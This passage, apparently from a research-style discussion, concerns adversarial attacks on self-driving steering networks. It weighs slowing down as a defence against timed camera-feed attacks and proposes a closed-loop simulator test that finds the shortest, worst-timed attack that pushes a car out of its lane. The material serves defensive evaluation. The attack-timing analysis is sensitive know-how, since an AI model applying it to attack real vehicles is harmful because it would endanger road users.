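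Slowing down helps more if the attack lasts for a fixed time, as an attack on the camera feed would. At 6 metres per second, a 2° steering error lasting one second moves the car 24 centimetres off its path and turns it 4.6° away from the correct heading. At 4 metres per second, these values fall to 11 centimetres and 3.0°. The difference could matter because Gao and colleagues found that some driving models failed to complete a turn after a rotation of 4°. Against a painted patch of fixed length, slowing down provides only more time, since the car still has to drive over the whole patch.

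Slowing down also leaves more grip for a correction. When Chen and colleagues cut the road's friction by 75%, as on ice, the share of sideways accidents that the interventions prevented fell from 47% to 18%. Unlike a detector, a lower speed works even if nobody notices the attack. But the car has to choose its speed from a map or another source that the attacker can't alter.

### Testing a defence at the worst moment

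Most of the studies of network defences report the average steering error or the share of images on which an attack succeeds. Both are poor measures of how well a defence handles timed attacks. Suppose one defence leaves a constant error of 0.2° throughout a one-minute drive at 20 metres per second. Another removes all error except during one second, when it is 5°. The second defence has the lower average error, 0.08° against 0.2°. But the network's normal corrections can keep the first car in its lane, while the other car leaves its lane less than half a second after the 5° error begins.

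A better test would measure lane departures in a closed loop. It could work as follows:

1. Drive a route in a simulator without an attack, and save the state of the simulation every 0.2 seconds.
2. Restart from each saved state and attack for 0.2, 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds, once to the left and once to the right.
3. Let the car drive on for a few seconds after the attack, and record whether any part of it crosses a lane line.
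4. Repeat all of this with the defence switched on.

For a one-minute drive, this takes 4,800 six-second runs, half of them with the defence switched on, or about eight hours of simulated driving. The main result would be the shortest attack that, timed for the worst possible moment, makes the car leave its lane. If researchers also varied the size of the steering error, they could map the smallest dangerous error at each point of the route and see whether it is smaller in corners than on straights. Sun and colleagues did not report such a map. The curb test by Kong and colleagues was a step in this direction, but they did not vary the moment of the attack.

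The simulator has to repeat a drive exactly, or chance differences will look like effects of timing. To make drives repeatable in CARLA, Ghalan and colleagues had to use a fixed time step and switch off background loading of textures.

The test route should include sharp corners. The test should also count lane departures with the defence on and no attack, since a defence that delays steering can cause departures by itself. The attacker should know how the defence works. Otherwise, a good result may only mean that the attack was designed for an undefended car.
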